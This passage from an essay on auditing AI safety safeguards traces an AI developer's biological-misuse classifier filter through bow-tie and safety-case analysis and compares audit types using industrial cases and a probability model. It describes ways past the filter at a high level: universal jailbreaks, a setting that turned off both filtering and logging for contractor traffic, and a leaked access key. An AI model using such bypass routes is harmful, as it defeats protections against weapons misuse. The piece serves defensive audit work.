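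| METR's review of the February 2026 risk report | Yes | Partly, through the evidence behind the report | No, though METR's own tests show what the model can do |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Yes | Partly | Partly, for monitoring of internal agents |
| Outside evaluation under the EU code | Not its purpose | Not its purpose | Only if the evaluators test the model with its safeguards on |
| Annual audit in Illinois from 2028 | Yes | Yes | Only if the framework sets a requirement that the auditor can test |
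| AAL-2 audit proposed by Brundage and colleagues | Yes | Yes | It depends on what the auditors choose to test |

Tests of a model's capabilities measure the hazard it poses, though they are easy to mistake for tests of a safeguard. If evaluators find that a model cannot help to make a weapon, the company may not need a safeguard yet. If they find that it can, they know how large the hazard is but still know nothing about how well the safeguard works.

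### The case for breadth

A deep audit examines an existing safeguard, so it can miss a company's worst problem if that problem is a missing safeguard. Most of the twelve frameworks scored near zero on looking for unknown risks, because they concentrate on a fixed list of known ones, such as weapons and cyberattacks. For loss of control over AI systems, companies typically described research they hoped to do instead of measures they would apply. An auditor who spent months on the safeguard against biological misuse could find no fault with it and never notice either gap, and an audit built on a bow-tie could miss them in the same way.

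Breadth also matters for the decision that follows a test. Suppose a safeguard fails before a planned release, the safety team reports this correctly, and an executive releases the model anyway. The public is no safer, even though the safety team has honestly described every part of the safeguard that an engineer would think to test. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often reserve discretion over major steps such as pausing development, and that it is unclear who has the final decision or a veto. A deep auditor might discover this too by tracing the safeguard as far as the release decision, much as an auditor at Texas City could have traced the broken alarm to the budget. But one executive's power to overrule the safety team affects every safeguard in the company, and a governance reviewer would look for it first.

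The third advantage is that a broad review can compare versions of a company's framework over time. Stelling and colleagues did this and found commitments that had become weaker or less specific without a clear justification. Several companies also measure their risk relative to competitors, so one company can use another's lower standard to justify lowering its own. Testing a safeguard would reveal neither problem. The safeguard could even pass this year's test only because the company had lowered the standard since last year. If critics of the Brumadinho audit are right, this happened there with the minimum safety margin.

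Broad reviews are also more practical, because anyone can read a published framework. Scorers need no permission, sign no confidentiality agreement and cannot have their findings redacted. They can compare twelve companies in one study, whereas METR needed special access to study four. Findings about governance may also last longer, because developers can change a model or a filter in an afternoon, and a detailed test of either may be out of date before the auditor finishes the report.

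These arguments are strongest when a broad review finds something missing. If a framework names nobody with the authority to stop a release, outsiders have good reason to worry, even if the company has an unwritten rule. A positive finding is much weaker evidence. In its framework, a company may name the right person, set a sensible threshold and promise a well-designed safeguard, and compliance reviewers may confirm that staff held every meeting and signed every form. But unless someone has also tried to get past the safeguard, nobody outside the company knows whether it would stop an attacker.

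## Tracing one AI safeguard: protection against biological misuse

In September 2026 Anthropic concluded that its latest model could meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document published with the model, says the company offers it under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to anybody and has strict filters on biology. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser filters, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Apart from the model's own training to refuse, the filters and the staff who suspend accounts are almost the only safeguards against the public getting dangerous knowledge from the model, which makes them a natural subject for a deep audit.

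The hypothetical audit below traces the filter from its purpose to the people who can switch it off. Anthropic is the main example because it has published a good deal about its filter, including some of the failures.

### The bow-tie for biological misuse

The hazard on this diagram is a model that has such knowledge and that the public can use. The top event is harder to define than petrol overflowing a tank, but a workable definition is that a malicious user gets enough specific and correct help from the model to overcome an obstacle that would otherwise have stopped the project. The consequences range from a failed attempt to a pandemic. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic gives priority to pathogens that could cause a pandemic. It expects chemical attacks to reach a catastrophic scale only through many smaller attacks, which would give the authorities chances to notice.

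The same report lists eight ways an attacker might get lasting help, one of them redacted. Most would not count as causes on a bow-tie. A jailbreak, for example, is a technique for getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards should stop, so it is a way for a barrier (the filter) to fail rather than a cause. The cause is a person who wants a weapon and asks the model for help. The published items reduce to three causes when sorted by how that person reaches the model.

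| Cause | Barriers before the top event | What can defeat the barriers |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious person asks for help through an ordinary account | Training to refuse, the filter, account suspension | A jailbreak, or a series of harmless-looking questions |
| A malicious person uses access that the filter does not cover | Vetting of users, monitoring of their use, searches for leaked access keys | A false identity, a stolen key, or a route that nobody has listed |
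| Somebody steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and a malicious person runs a copy | Security around the weights, removal of dangerous material from the training data | A skilled insider, a state-backed thief, or further training of the stolen model |

The filter provides most of the protection on the first line. Anthropic acknowledges that publicly known jailbreaks get past the trained refusals of most models that lack a filter, so refusal training offers little protection on its own. The filter consists of classifiers, which are AI models trained to recognise dangerous content. They read both the user's messages and the model's answers, and can block the exchange as it happens.

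The filter gives no protection on the third line, because someone who stole the model would run it without the filter. Removing dangerous material from the training data still gives some protection after a theft, though Anthropic thinks a sophisticated attacker could undo it with further training. The company considers its weights hard for most attackers to steal, but it excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that claim. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, called an earlier exclusion of insiders dubious because many outsiders can hack an insider. It found Google DeepMind's more modest security claim credible but the security itself inadequate, and it found xAI's claim to be safe from theft very implausible.

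Some companies publish a model's weights, so attackers can get them without stealing them. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it retrained them to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that outside assessors reviewed this work instead of repeating it, because few organisations apart from the large developers have the means to repeat it. The assessors' advice led OpenAI to change the final method.

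The company has few barriers to the right of the top event. It can suspend the account and inform the authorities. After that, preventing or limiting harm depends on suppliers who refuse to sell materials, the police and public health services. Account suspension can belong on either side of the diagram, depending on when it happens. If help accumulates over weeks, suspending the user on the third day may prevent the top event, while doing so on the fortieth may only limit the harm.

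Risk analysts have drawn bow-ties for AI before, but for broader top events, such as loss of human control over AI. In bow-ties this broad, items like "international governance" or "alignment techniques" are drawn as barriers, although neither can detect a particular danger and stop it. The same technique may also appear on several lines as if each appearance were a separate barrier. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) shows how analysts could adapt bow-ties and fault trees to AI. It finds that published scenarios usually cover only part of the chain from hazard to harm, and that attempts to quantify the risk tend to overlook how the probability of one event depends on other events. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), most organisations do not systematically list how people could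 misuse their systems. A bow-tie for one kind of misuse is easier to limit to real barriers, but those barriers may still depend on one another.

### The argument behind the filter

In other industries, companies often have to present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some AI developers have begun to document tests of their safeguards in a similar way. Anthropic published such an argument in May 2025 and updated it in February 2026.

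The argument starts from the claim that making a biological weapon takes months, so a non-expert would need dozens of answers spread over weeks. A jailbreak gives that much help only if it works on nearly any question in the field without making the answers worse. Such jailbreaks are rare, and Anthropic expects to notice and fix any that become public. The other routes, such as misusing an exemption or stealing the weights, are difficult. Anthropic therefore called the remaining risk "very low but not negligible" in February.

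An auditor can use this argument as a list of facts to check. AI Lab Watch thought in 2025 that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had given decent evidence for their filters, but not a full and valid safety case. Touzet and colleagues object more generally that a safety case cannot replace a full set of scenarios, because it is not meant to cover every way things could go wrong. The argument can also rest on an unwritten assumption, such as that the filter is switched on.

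### What the filter has to achieve

Anthropic aims for its stronger set of safeguards to withstand persistent attempts at misuse. The standard it recommends to the whole industry requires a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic wrote this standard and then judged itself to have met it. Neither the aim nor the standard contains a number, so an auditor could not use them as performance requirements.

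The closest thing to a reliability figure is a 2025 forecast by Anthropic, which expected a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. As a requirement, this would allow the filter to be largely ineffective on 10 to 20 per cent of days. The lower figure matches HSE's limit for an ordinary alarm and its operator, so the forecast is not absurd. But an attacker, unlike petrol, can wait for a day when the safeguard fails. If each day independently has a 10 per cent chance of such a failure, a person who tries every day for a month has a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of finding at least one. Whether one day is enough depends on whether an attacker needs weeks of help, as claimed.

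The share of days on which a jailbreak is available is roughly the number of new ones per day multiplied by the number of days each takes to fix. If a new public jailbreak appears every 60 days, the share is 10 per cent when repairs take six days and 20 per cent when they take twelve. As of February 2026, Anthropic had known of no such public jailbreak for more than six months, which was better than it had forecast. But the jailbreaks that testers had reported privately took longer to fix than the company had hoped. An auditor would ask for the date of every report and repair, then recalculate the share as if the private jailbreaks had been public.

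The auditor would also check how the company decides that a model needs the filter. In one trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent, and those using Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 per cent, with a margin of 13 points. The ratio was 2.53, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8. Taking the margin into account, the ratio could lie anywhere from about 2.0 to 3.0, so the trial could not settle on which side of the threshold the model fell. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway, which was the sensible reading of an uncertain result. (Every participant's plan still contained critical failures.)

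Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a revised threshold for help with novel weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers, while the new wording covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that the substitution of experts is the main danger but worries about considering only that danger. The change may have good scientific grounds, but after Brumadinho an auditor would want to know who proposed it, who approved it, and whether any model was about to meet the old threshold.

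### Where the filter runs

An auditor would next ask for a list of every way a person can send text to the model, with a note of whether the filter covers each one. Anthropic has published part of such a list. In February 2026, the stronger safeguards covered its more capable models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Claude Haiku 4.5 and various older models had only the basic safeguards, which rely on training the model to refuse and include no real-time filter of this kind.

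Some users of the strongest models were exempt from the filter. One large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people had them. A version for the US government also ran without the filter, on isolated networks open only to people with security clearances. Since November 2025, Anthropic has granted exemptions at large organisations to individual employees who need them rather than to whole organisations, which makes the list of exemptions easier to audit.

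Anthropic regularly sends identical test requests through its own service and through the cloud services of Amazon and Google to check that the filter works the same way everywhere. This is a good functional test, and most industrial plants could not run a comparable one so often. But it covers only the platforms on the company's list.

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that the February report's list of exemptions had left out a large group of users. The company pays outside contractors to converse with its models and rate the answers, and it uses the results for training. The Next Web reports that the filter did not run on any of this traffic from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with the filter, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The largest exemption in the February report covered a fifth as many people.

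The cause was a setting attached to each request that Anthropic had intended for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so no reviewer would have seen a dangerous conversation. Outside firms had vetted the contractors, and many of these firms "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". (CB-1 is Anthropic's label for the danger from people with basic technical training who seek a known weapon.) Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the firms.

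Getting past this filter did not require a jailbreak. A test request from a contractor's account would have revealed the gap within seconds, but someone first had to think of contractors as users. In 2025, while the gap was open, the blog AI Lab Watch wrote that some companies' safeguards looked adequate if enabled, but that it was unclear whether they ran all the time.

Anthropic then had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message that people had sent during the period for harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which testers had tried to provoke dangerous answers. Staff read the 62 and 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though the content of a handful of conversations had both harmless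 and harmful applications.

This is fairly reassuring about the 11 months, though how reassuring depends on how much the reviewing model missed. An auditor could measure that by hiding known dangerous transcripts among the rest and counting how many the model flagged. The auditor would also want people to read some of the 757 transcripts from staff, since the bow-tie doesn't rule out an attacker who is an employee.

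Anthropic rightly concluded that the discovery increased the likelihood of "other, similar issues unknown to us", and it corrected its February rating of the risk from very low to low. In its February argument, Anthropic had addressed jailbreaks carefully but had not considered the contractors' platform.

### How testers attack the filter

Anthropic pays outside hackers to look for jailbreaks. Approved participants try to get informative answers to eight harmful biological questions that the filter should block, and an automated system grades the results. The company pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and an average of more than 100 hackers a month have taken part since May 2025. The programme and other outside tests have found jailbreaks, and by February Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent. In limited testing, most of the jailbreaks appeared to make the model's answers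 worse, sometimes much worse.

The programme gives people a good reason to look for faults, but its reliance on eight questions is a weakness. Anthropic trains its filter on what the hackers do, so the filter may become better at protecting those eight answers than others. An auditor could ask biologists to write new questions that the company has never seen, and compare the results with those for the original eight. Biologists could also regrade some of the answers to check whether the automated system had dismissed any useful ones. The auditor would also need the full record of attempts, because a month without a jailbreak is weak evidence that the filter works if the best hackers weren't trying to break it.

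According to the blogger thezvi, Anthropic's August report suggests that the UK government's AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other channels are. The blogger also doubts that the institute is near the limit of what is possible. So when other testers find nothing, the filter may still have faults that the institute would find. Anthropic aims to make its internal testers better at finding jailbreaks than all participants in its public programme combined. An auditor can check that goal by having both groups attack the same version of the filter.

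The result also depends on which versions of the model testers are allowed to use. For some tests of GPT-5 and other models, OpenAI gave outside organisations versions with and without safeguards. Testers need both because, if the protected model gives no dangerous help, they cannot otherwise tell whether the filter blocked the answer or the model did not know it. OpenAI's biology experts also tried their own scenarios on a version that answers any request, which tested how hazardous the model's answers could be rather than how well the filter worked.

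OpenAI offers to pay its assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the result. Under its contracts, the outputs of unreleased models are confidential, and assessors need OpenAI's written approval before they publish. An auditor would need firmer rights, including the right to say that a test had failed without describing how. This would give the public important information without helping an attacker much.

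The evidence from other developers was thinner when the blog AI Lab Watch compared four of them in 2025. Google DeepMind used classifiers but gave almost no information about how well they worked. xAI reported that its model answered none of the harmful requests in its test by default and 1 per cent with a jailbreak. However, AI Lab Watch noted that the model did not refuse direct requests about a known chemical weapon, though it acknowledged that xAI might have made its filter narrow on purpose. The companies have since replaced the models in the comparison.

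In mid-2026 Anthropic withdrew a model after somebody found a way round its safeguards against cyberattacks, and then added a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. This is good evidence that the company fixed a known fault, but it is not an estimate of how often the classifier will stop new techniques.

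### From an alert to a suspended account

Blocking an answer is only a partial success if the same person can try again later. The auditor would therefore pick some alerts and follow each from when the filter triggered to the final decision about the account.

The filter produces too many alerts for staff to investigate them all. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards on all topics together triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). When a safeguard triggers, a weaker model answers the user. Suppose the rate is 5 per cent, one session in a million comes from somebody planning a biological attack, and the filter catches every one. Then only one alert in 50,000 concerns a real attacker. Staff therefore need a way to rank alerts, and the auditor would have to test the ranking as well as the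 filter.

A developer can recheck its records later with slower, more accurate classifiers. In 2025 Anthropic described such monitoring as a possible way to discover jailbreaks in actual use. By February 2026 it had given the monitoring less priority because the results had not been "actionable enough". That may be a reasonable use of staff time, but it leaves fewer ways to notice a dangerous conversation that the filter missed. The auditor would ask to see the results that led to the decision and whatever now serves the same purpose.

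Companies do act on some cases. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers operations its staff disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports that these operations included research that could have led to biological weapons. Anthropic says it used the cases to improve its safeguards and shared information with the authorities where appropriate. The cases show that the last part of the chain can work, but not how often it does, because they don't include people who went unnoticed. For each case, an auditor would want the times of the first suspicious request, the first alert, the first human review and the suspension, and would check whether the same person came back under another name.

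Another incident on the contractors' platform shows why all those times matter. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. One of the models was Claude Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable, which they could reach for about two weeks without the biological filter. The route had been open for several weeks when Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it. Measured from the first misuse, the response took weeks, and almost all of that time passed before the misuse was detected.

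How fast the company must respond depends on how much help an attacker needs. Suspending an account within two days will usually be soon enough if attackers need weeks of help, but even an hour may be too slow if one good conversation is enough. Anthropic expects attackers to need weeks but says it cannot be confident. thezvi objects that a project may be held up by one particular problem, which a single conversation could solve. Anthropic's own trial gives this objection some support, because two days with the model more than doubled the scores for a written plan. It also supports the company's view, because every plan still had critical failures that further help might have removed. An auditor could not settle this dispute but could insist that the company choose a response time and state which assumption it rests on.

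The auditor could then test the time in practice with a drill. With senior managers' permission, a tester would use a harmless account to imitate the signs of misuse, preferably on a Sunday night, without warning the staff on duty. The duty roster, the number of alerts per person and the reviewers' knowledge of biology would help explain the result. Norway's regulator treats such things as performance-influencing factors, but a company could have good figures for all of them and still fail the drill.

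### Changes to the filter and the model

Anthropic has changed its filter repeatedly, both to make it more robust and to reduce its cost, whereas a relief valve may stay the same for years. Before deploying a significantly changed version, Anthropic generally runs a dedicated programme in which hackers attack the filter. This rule is sound, but its effectiveness depends heavily on who decides which changes are significant. The auditor would compare the list of all changes with the list of tests and look for untested changes, especially those made to save money.

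In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Claude Fable 5 blocked by about 85 per cent, because the filter had been stopping too many harmless ones. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filter still blocked work with both good and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. Researchers had good reason to want the change, and fewer false alarms should also make real misuse easier to find. To check whether the change also let harmful requests through, an auditor would collect requests that the old version blocked and the new one allows, and have biologists read a random sample of the answers.

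The model behind the filter changes too. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. The August change came between the two releases, so the auditor would first establish which version of the safeguards Fable 5.1 has. Even an identical filter needs a new test when the model improves, because a more capable model may phrase dangerous answers in ways that are new to the filter, or draw more useful conclusions from harmless-looking questions. Skipping that test risks the same kind of mistake as the unchecked design changes at nuclear plants.

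Another version followed two months later. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an expanded programme through which life scientists can apply for the less restricted model. With releases this close together, the auditor would have to leave the company a set of tests to run on each new version, and return without notice to check whether it runs them.

### Who can switch it off

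The contractors' traffic went unfiltered because of one setting, so the auditor would ask for a list of every person and program able to change it. The auditor would also check that a sample of recent changes each had a recorded reason, an approval and an end date. Next, an engineer without the necessary permission would try to switch off the filter in a test environment, and the auditor would see whether anyone receives an alarm. The alarm is essential because the setting that disabled the filter also disabled the records that could have revealed the problem.

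Customers' exemptions need the same treatment. Anthropic vets applicants by hand, monitors how they use the model and looks for leaked keys, but it has redacted some details of the vetting for public safety. An auditor would need the unredacted criteria and some complete applications, including rejected ones. An application under a false name, arranged with the company's leadership, would test the procedure better than interviews would.

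Executives can also make the filter irrelevant by releasing a model that it cannot protect. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether somebody can misuse AI to build a biological weapon depends on developers' safeguards and on how they test them. In November 2026 he announced that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the aim as keeping safety measures in step with development.

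The pause shows that, at least this time, the state of the filter influenced a decision worth a great deal of money, though it does not change the filters on models that people already use. The auditor would want to see the test results that led to the pause and the result required to end it. If nobody has written down that requirement, the company may find it hard to resist declaring the filters good enough once a competitor releases a better model. The auditor would also ask who could object. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from its management, can demand an outside review of the company's risk reports, but The Next Web notes that it had not done so for the August report.

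### Where the industrial comparison strains

Attackers adapt and will look for the weakest part of a filter, so a test that the filter passed loses value over time even if the developer changes nothing. The auditor also has to be careful about what it publishes. HSE can print the exact height at which an alarm should sound, but a detailed account of a filter's limits could help somebody get past it. Anthropic redacted one of the eight routes to misuse it listed, and a section on its safeguards, for this reason.

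The second difficulty is estimating how often a filter fails. If it blocked all 300 attacks in a random sample of those it will ever face, an auditor could be 95 per cent confident that it lets through fewer than about 1 in 100. But nobody can draw that sample, because it would have to include attacks that people have not invented yet.

Even a correct average could mislead. Suppose a filter lets through 1 per cent of attempts at random, and an attacker needs 30 useful answers. The attacker would need about 3,000 attempts, nearly all of them blocked, which would give staff many chances to notice. Now suppose that 99 attack methods never work and one always does. The average is still 1 per cent, but an attacker who knows the working method needs only 30 attempts and sets off no alerts. This is why Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks, and why an auditor should ask about the worst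 method found as well as the average.

The barriers may also fail together. The filter, the model's refusals and the later review of conversations can all depend on similar AI models, or on examples that one model wrote. Anthropic observes that many jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, and sees this as an advantage because one repair may fix several. But the same overlap could let one new attack defeat several barriers at once. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards both singly and in combination, because safeguards that work individually can still fail when combined. An auditor would also ask which models and training data the barriers share, and check whether attacks that get past one barrier also get past the next. The flag on the contractors' traffic was a simpler common cause, and finding it required no knowledge of machine learning.

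Touzet and colleagues point to a deeper difference between AI and the industries they studied, which include nuclear power and aviation. Those industries combine probability estimates with firm guarantees about certain failures, which engineers can derive from the design. Developers train AI models instead of specifying how they work, so nobody can yet derive such a guarantee from a model's internal structure. The inspectors at D.C. Cook could work from drawings, but auditors have no equivalent document showing how a classifier will handle a sentence that wasn't in its training data.

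An AI filter is easier to test than a relief valve. Testing the valve may require a shutdown, but auditors can send a filter thousands of test requests an hour while it is in normal use, and they can try attacks on an exact copy that would be too risky on the original. They can also test from every type of account, including a contractor's, as long as somebody keeps the list of accounts complete.

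## What one audited safeguard says about the rest

Tracing the biological filter from end to end could take an auditor months, and the result would describe only one safeguard. The same company also has to protect its model's weights from theft, limit cyberattacks and monitor the AI agents its own staff use. A good result for the filter may justify some confidence in the safeguards for those tasks too. How much confidence it justifies depends on who chose the filter for the audit and whether safeguards at the same company tend to be similar in quality.

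### The audits compared

The table compares some of the earlier cases on four points.

| Audit | What the auditors sampled | Who chose it | Did they check the function? | Did the findings lead to action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas City, 2001 and 2004 | Management systems in some of the units | BP's auditors | Hardly | Often late |
| D.C. Cook, 1987 | One backup cooling system | The owner | Yes, mainly through the design | The owner fixed many faults but not the process that produced them |
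| D.C. Cook, 1997 | Emergency cooling | The regulator | Yes, through drawings and calculations | The owner shut down both reactors |
| Davis-Besse, 2000 | Component cooling water | The regulator | Yes, through calculations and test records | The owner logged the faults, but reviewers had doubts about the same tank in 2002 |
| Unilever's bow-tie audits | Barriers against several top events per site | The auditors, with site staff | Mostly through interviews and records | Unilever's team published no figures |
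| Brumadinho, 2018 | One dam | Vale, which also chose the auditors | Yes, through measurements and calculations | The auditors certified the dam despite a low result |
| Gullfaks A, 2025 | Selected safety functions | The regulator | Yes, with tests on board | Equinor had dealt with two earlier findings; the new ones are recent |
| Anthropic's routine filter checks | Its own service and two cloud platforms | Anthropic | Yes, with test requests | The checks did not cover the contractors' platform, where the filter was off |

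Most of these cases are famous, some because of what happened afterwards, so we cannot tell from them which of the four points matters most. But they do show that getting one right is not enough. The engineers at Brumadinho examined the right dam and calculated a worrying figure, but their client needed them to sign off on the dam. At Davis-Besse the regulator had good reasons for the system it chose, but the corrosion was outside that system.

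Davis-Besse also had a weakness in the last column. The NRC found five violations there in 2000 but did not formally cite the owner for any of them, because they carried little risk and the owner had entered them in its own programme for correcting faults. The NRC therefore relied on the owner to correct its own faults, which the owner later turned out to be bad at. In its summary of the 16 design inspections of the 1990s, the NRC found that poor repairs often came from weak analysis of the causes or from a failure to make anyone responsible for the problem.

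### A model with two kinds of developer

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how far one result can generalise. Suppose that an AI developer is either sound or weak, and that an outsider considers the two equally likely. Each safeguard has a 5 per cent chance of being defective at a sound developer and a 50 per cent chance at a weak one. Within each kind of developer, defects in different safeguards are independent. A deep auditor picks one safeguard at random, finds an existing defect 90 per cent of the time and never reports a defect that isn't there.

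Before any audit, the probability that a given safeguard is defective is

0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.275.

A deep audit comes out clean if the safeguard works or if the auditor misses the defect. At a sound developer the probability of a clean result is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.955. At a weak one it is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. The average is 0.7525, so the probability that the audited safeguard is defective despite its clean result is

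0.275 × 0.1 / 0.7525 = 0.037.

The other safeguards benefit only because the developer now looks less likely to be weak. That probability falls from 50 per cent to 0.5 × 0.55 / 0.7525, which is 36.5 per cent. For each safeguard that nobody has audited, the probability of a defect becomes

0.635 × 0.05 + 0.365 × 0.5 = 0.214.

The clean audit therefore lowers the risk for the audited safeguard from 27.5 to 3.7 per cent, but for the others only to about 21 per cent.

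Finding a defect changes the probabilities much more. An auditor finds one with probability 0.45 at a weak developer and 0.045 at a sound one, a ratio of ten to one. Finding one therefore raises the probability that the developer is weak to 10/11, or 91 per cent, and the probability of a defect in each of the other safeguards to about 46 per cent. Repairing the audited safeguard does not lower that second figure. A company that announces it has found and fixed a serious fault therefore gives outsiders reason to worry about its other safeguards, unless it has checked them too.

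Suppose instead that the check is a review of the developer's policies, which 70 per cent of sound developers and 40 per cent of weak ones pass. After a pass, the probability that the developer is weak is 0.4 / (0.7 + 0.4), or 36.4 per cent, and each safeguard has about a 21 per cent chance of being defective. Unaudited safeguards have the same chance of being defective after a clean deep audit. With these inputs, sound developers pass either check about 1.75 times as often as weak ones, so the two checks provide similar evidence about the developer.

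The difference is largest where two safeguards protect against the same disaster and both must fail. On a bow-tie diagram, they would sit on the same line. The probability that both are defective starts at

0.5 × 0.05² + 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.126.

If one of the two safeguards passes a deep audit, both can be defective only if the auditor missed a defect in the audited one. The probability that both are defective therefore falls to 0.126 × 0.1 / 0.7525, or 1.7 per cent. After a clean policy review, that probability is 0.636 × 0.05² + 0.364 × 0.5², or about 9 per cent.

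| Evidence | Audited safeguard defective | Each other safeguard defective | Audited safeguard and its partner both defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 27.5% | 12.6% |
| Clean policy review only | 21% | 21% | 9% |
| Clean deep audit only | 3.7% | 21% | 1.7% |
| Both clean | 2.6% | 16% | 1.1% |
| Deep audit finds a defect | 100% until repaired | 46% | 46% until repaired |

The fall to 1.7 per cent applies only to the line that includes the audited safeguard. On another line, where neither safeguard was audited, the probability after a clean deep audit is about 9 per cent, no better than after the policy review. A clean audit of the biological filter would be good evidence about public misuse of the model but weak evidence about theft of its weights.

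### What the result depends on

If a better policy review passed 90 per cent of sound developers and only 10 per cent of weak ones, a clean result would lower the risk for every safeguard to 9.5 per cent. That is far lower than the risk one deep audit leaves for the safeguards it doesn't cover. For the pair, the probability would be 2.7 per cent, still above the 1.7 per cent after a deep audit. To match the deep audit's figure, the review would have to pass sound developers about 16 times as often as weak ones.

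Few reviews are likely to separate companies so well. D.C. Cook had good engineering ratings before the 1997 inspection. Reviewers at Texas City did recognise that the refinery was in trouble, but they looked at spending, overdue repairs and the condition of equipment as well as policies.

Evidence from another field is discouraging. *Meta‐audit of laboratory ISO accreditation inspections* (Wilson, Smye and Wallace, 2015) re-examined 333 internal audits that a public health laboratory carried out over 14 years to check its compliance with an international standard. The auditors found nothing wrong in 143 of them, and in another 170 they found only breaches that were unlikely to affect a test result or the service. One audit concerned a fault that probably did affect results, an error in using a machine that counts bacterial colonies. The laboratory had discovered that fault through test samples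 sent from outside, not through its audits.

Wilson and colleagues conclude that such audits work like a poor screening test. They openly oppose this kind of accreditation, and their evidence from one laboratory, apparently a good one, cannot show how many bad laboratories the same audits would expose. The audits may also have kept staff careful. But if reviewers mostly find trivial breaches at good and bad companies alike, their verdict provides little information. In the model, if 55 per cent of sound developers and 50 per cent of weak ones pass a review, a pass lowers the risk only from 27.5 to 26 per cent.

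The deep audit may also find fewer defects than assumed. If the auditor finds only 60 per cent of defects, a clean result leaves a 13 per cent chance that the audited safeguard is defective, and the figure for the pair rises from 1.7 per cent to 6 per cent. The detection rate depends largely on what the auditor does. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the American standard for auditing a company's controls over its financial reporting, ranks the evidence from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them, inspecting documents and performing the control again. It never accepts asking alone as enough. An auditor who traced a safeguard entirely through interviews might have a detection rate no better than a reviewer's.

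Letting the developer pick the safeguard makes the biggest difference. Suppose it has ten safeguards and offers one it knows works. Even a weak developer almost always has at least one (the chance that all ten are defective is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000), so both kinds of developer pass and the auditor learns almost nothing about which kind this is. The other nine safeguards' average chance of being defective rises from 27.5 to about 30.5 per cent, because the developer has removed a working one from the group. If the auditor chooses but the developer has a month to repair the chosen safeguard, the audit may be accurate about that safeguard and still provide no evidence about the rest.

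The model assumes that safeguards at one company share only a general level of quality. They may also be vulnerable to common-cause failures, which the NRC says can involve programmes and people as well as equipment. In the extreme case, where one flaw always disables both safeguards in a pair, the probability that both are defective is 27.5 per cent before any audit and 3.7 per cent after a clean audit of either. Auditing one safeguard then also tests the other, but the second safeguard adds no protection.

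There is little evidence about how strongly the quality of different safeguards is correlated within a company. If it were not correlated at all, an audit of one safeguard could not justify any confidence in another. At D.C. Cook, engineers made the same kind of mistake about instrument errors in two different systems, ten years apart. After the corrosion at Davis-Besse, the owner's reviewers applied a strict standard and found that 7 of 15 important systems fell short in some respect, which is close to the hypothetical 50 per cent for a weak developer.

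### Choosing what to audit

Financial auditors have long faced a similar choice, because they can't test every control in a large company. The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies, requires them to work from the top down. They start with the ways the accounts could be seriously wrong, then look at controls that affect the entire company, and only then select particular controls to test. For an AI developer, the equivalent is to start by drawing the bow-ties and listing the safeguards on each line, along with everywhere each one should be running.

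The auditor should check the developer's list, since Anthropic's left out the contractors' platform. For instance, the auditor could start with the records of computing use and ask the developer to explain any traffic that the list does not account for.

With a map, the auditor can choose which safeguards to test by risk, as the NRC's teams did. The best candidates are safeguards that are nearly the only protection on a path to a catastrophe, or that protection on several paths depends on. In financial audits, the PCAOB does not require auditors to test a redundant control unless redundancy is itself one of the company's aims. That rule carries over poorly because redundancy is nearly always an aim when protecting against a catastrophe, so an auditor who has tested the filter still has reason to test the safeguards behind it.

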